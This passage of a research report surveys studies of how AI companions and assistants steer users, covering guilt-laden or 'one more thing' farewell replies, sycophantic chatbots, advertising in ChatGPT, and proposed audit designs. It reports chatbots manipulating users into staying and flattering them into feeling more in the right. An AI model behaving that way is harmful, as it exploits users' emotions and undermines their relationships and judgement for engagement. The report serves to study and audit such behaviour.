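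In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two readers checked the companion's reply for tactics such as guilt, pressure to answer or a hint that the user was about to miss something. They found at least one in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, but in none from Flourish, a wellness app. The headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%.

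The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but a language model wrote the user's messages. The conversations were also very short, so the rates may differ for people who have used an app for months. The audit also doesn't show why the apps reply this way. Developers may have instructed the models to do it or trained them on engagement, or the models may have learned it from romantic fiction. De Freitas and colleagues cite Flourish as a sign that a company's aims matter, which is plausible, but Flourish is only one app.

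To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 participants chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then send a farewell. Each person got one of six replies at random and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user well | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |
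| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

The last reply produced nearly 16 times as many messages as the neutral one (up to 14 times, according to the abstract), though it added only 82 seconds. Some of the effect may have nothing to do with manipulation. People who hear "one more thing" tend to ask what it is, even if it is a useful reminder about a dentist's appointment. Researchers could measure how much the empty promise adds by including a group that gets such a reminder.

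In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the same hook after a long chat raised curiosity from 52 to 68 points out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57, so expected enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. In another experiment, 1,137 people read such exchanges and rated all five emotional replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. These tactics are therefore only partly covert, since people can recognise them when asked.

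Readers were more inclined to quit the app after replies in which the chatbot claimed to be needy or pretended to grab the user, but not after the "one more thing" reply. A company that tracked only engagement and cancellations would therefore have good reason to keep the "one more thing" reply.

### Being told that you are right

Sycophancy can hold a user's attention without any hook. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, the researchers randomly assigned 800 people to a chatbot that endorsed their actions or one that did not, and each person discussed a conflict from their own life with it over eight turns.

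People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot judged themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies better and were 0.61 points more willing to return to it. The "dependence" in the paper's title is based on this stated willingness after one conversation, not on later use.

Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as objective, fair or honest, which suggests that many of them didn't notice the influence even though the flattery was on the screen. In another experiment, the researchers told some people that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery affected them just as much, so labelling a system as AI is unlikely to protect its users.

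These experiments had no neutral chatbot. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done, and its criticism may explain some of the difference in results. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. The study randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions over three weeks, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions.

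People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Satisfaction with real social life was also lower (5.51 versus 5.70), although people spent as much time with others as before. Both effects are small (about 0.2 standard deviations).

The second result can't be compared with the no-AI group, because that group answered surveys only at the start and end, and the question about social satisfaction was in the surveys that AI users completed during the three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it.

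Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic style, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. A company that chose between versions by user preference would have picked this one, much as users in the early test before the GPT-4o update favoured the more flattering model.

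### Advertising in assistants

A company that puts advertising in its assistant has to please advertisers as well as users. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the advertisements were available in 89 countries by 21 October, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users by then.

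OpenAI chooses advertisements in ChatGPT using the current conversation, past chats and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements, as AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reported when the advertising test began. Users can opt out of personalisation, but OpenAI still uses the current chat. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out over several turns what the user is looking for, before an auction decides which advertisement appears.

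OpenAI says that advertisements are clearly labelled, stay separate from the answers and do not influence them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. If so, users can see the commercial goal but less of how it is pursued, because they may not know which remark, perhaps from weeks earlier, led to an advertisement.

Advertising is also becoming more conversational. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. Users should know that such an agent represents a business, but the assistant in the two-novels experiment changed participants' choices even though they knew about the seller.

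### Asking matched questions

An audit can test OpenAI's claim that advertisers do not influence answers. The auditor asks the same questions under two conditions that differ only in the sponsor, then compares the recommendations.

In an invented example, an auditor writes 400 different questions about running shoes. She asks each question twice, once to a copy of the assistant sponsored by Alder and once to a copy sponsored by Birch, in random order and with a new conversation each time. She removes anything labelled as an advertisement from the answers, then records whether each one recommends Alder first.

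| | Birch sponsors: Alder first | Birch sponsors: Alder not first |
|---|---|---|
| Alder sponsors: Alder first | 90 | 60 |
| Alder sponsors: Alder not first | 20 | 230 |

Alder comes first in 150 answers (37.5%) when it is the sponsor and in 110 (27.5%) when Birch is, a difference of 10 percentage points. The two answers disagree on 80 questions, and 60 of those disagreements favour the sponsor. Random variation should produce disagreements in each direction equally often. If sponsorship made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100,000 audits.

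The auditor can find the source of the difference by testing a third copy with no sponsor. If that copy puts Alder first for 112 questions (28%), the assistant is promoting Alder when Alder pays and not ranking it lower when Birch pays. The auditor should also compare what the answers leave out. An assistant could recommend Alder equally often in every condition but mention that Alder's soles wear out quickly only when Birch is the sponsor.

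To find out how much this changes what people buy, the auditor would have to show the different answers to randomly assigned shoppers.

Only the provider can change the sponsor directly, so outsiders have to test its influence indirectly. Comparing free accounts with paid ones that carry no advertisements is easy but unreliable, because the two may run on different models. An auditor can do better by working with an advertiser that switches its campaign on and off on randomly chosen days, and asking the same questions every day. Model updates would then affect both kinds of day about equally. The test would still miss a lasting arrangement that doesn't depend on whether a campaign is running.

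New test accounts also have no history, so an auditor using them would miss steering that relies on what an assistant remembers about a person. To test for this, the auditor must first give pairs of accounts identical histories, such as several weeks of conversations about a knee injury.

Companies already measure the effect of advertisements on sales. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI is piloting tests that compare regions to find out how many purchases happened only because of the advertising. These tests measure steering, in the sense of a difference in behaviour, for the advertiser's benefit. They could also record how satisfied buyers were a month later and whether they knew why they had seen the advertisement.

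### Is engagement a sign of usefulness?

Providers can reasonably argue that high engagement doesn't prove steering, because people return to things that help them. Someone learning Spanish will talk more to a good tutor than to a bad one, and a lonely person may value an hour's conversation for its own sake. Low use doesn't prove that an assistant is good either, since people abandon useless ones.

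Usage logs alone cannot show whether a chatbot is steering its users. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues, in which the kind of chatbot people used had no significant effect. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but heavy use may have made them lonely, or they may have used it more because they were already lonely.

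A provider could look for steering by training two versions of a model from the same starting point. It would train one to maximise return visits and conversation length, and the other on users' judgements a week later of whether a conversation had helped them. New users would state what they want from the assistant and how much time they want to spend on it before the provider randomly assigned them to a version for several months. The provider would include everyone it assigned in its analysis, even those who leave.

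If users of the engagement version spend more time and also learn more Spanish, the extra use probably reflects usefulness. If they spend more time than they intended, learn no more and feel no better, the provider can't defend the extra use on those grounds. Companionship is harder to judge because the conversation may itself be the benefit. Researchers can also explain the difference between the versions at the end and let people choose which to keep. If people knowingly choose the engagement version, that gives the provider some support, but attachment created by that version may influence their choice.

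The published experiments offer partial evidence. In Kirk and colleagues' study, relationship-seeking made the AI more engaging, but users did not find it more helpful, so usefulness does not explain that part of its appeal. But users' ratings can mislead. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people rated sycophantic conversations as more helpful than neutral ones, although the advice was more self-centred. Results from outside the chat, such as an exam grade or whether a dispute ended, are more convincing than ratings given inside it.

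In both studies, the researchers chose the chatbot's manner themselves, so the results show how warmth and flattery affect people. Finding out whether training for engagement produces warmth and flattery would still require comparing chatbots trained on different objectives.

### Following people for weeks

To measure influence that builds up over time, researchers need repeated surveys and a comparison group that does not use the system but answers the same questions on the same days. The surveys should cover users' relationships, their wellbeing and any belief or purchase the system might promote. They should continue after access ends, because a change that disappears within a week matters less than one that lasts for months.

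New users are the easiest to study. Researchers can recruit people who want to try a companion app and make a randomly chosen half wait two months. They also need to ask the waiting group about other chatbots, because some people will use one in the meantime. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, as in the sycophancy study, they would need about 390 people remaining in each group at the end.

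Existing users are harder to study. If researchers ask half of them to stop using the app, these people may feel worse because they miss it, which would make the app look beneficial. Following them long enough for the initial loss to fade would help. The most attached users may also refuse to take part, although they are the most important people to study.

To learn whether any influence was covert, researchers should finish by asking every participant what, if anything, the system seemed to be encouraging.

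### Who can run these audits

Gausen lists five ways to evaluate influence: checking whether a model refuses to manipulate, running automated conversations with simulated users, having experts try to provoke bad behaviour, monitoring usage data, and running randomised trials with people. She ranks them roughly by complexity and cost, with human trials highest. Ease of access doesn't follow the same order, because outsiders with enough money can run a trial with people, but only the provider has the complete usage data.

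| Audit | What outsiders can do | What needs the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Farewell replies | Test any public app with new accounts | Measure how replies affect existing users |
| Matched questions | Compare answers as an advertiser's campaign goes on and off | Change the sponsor and nothing else |
| Training objectives | Train small open models and test them on volunteers | Compare versions of the actual product |
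| Influence over weeks | Recruit new users and a waiting group | Link the results to full usage records |

Donated chats can partly replace the provider's records. They show what the assistant wrote, but not the hidden instructions behind it, the advertisements that lost the auction, or the replies other users got to the same question. People embarrassed by their attachment to a companion may also be the least willing to donate their conversations.
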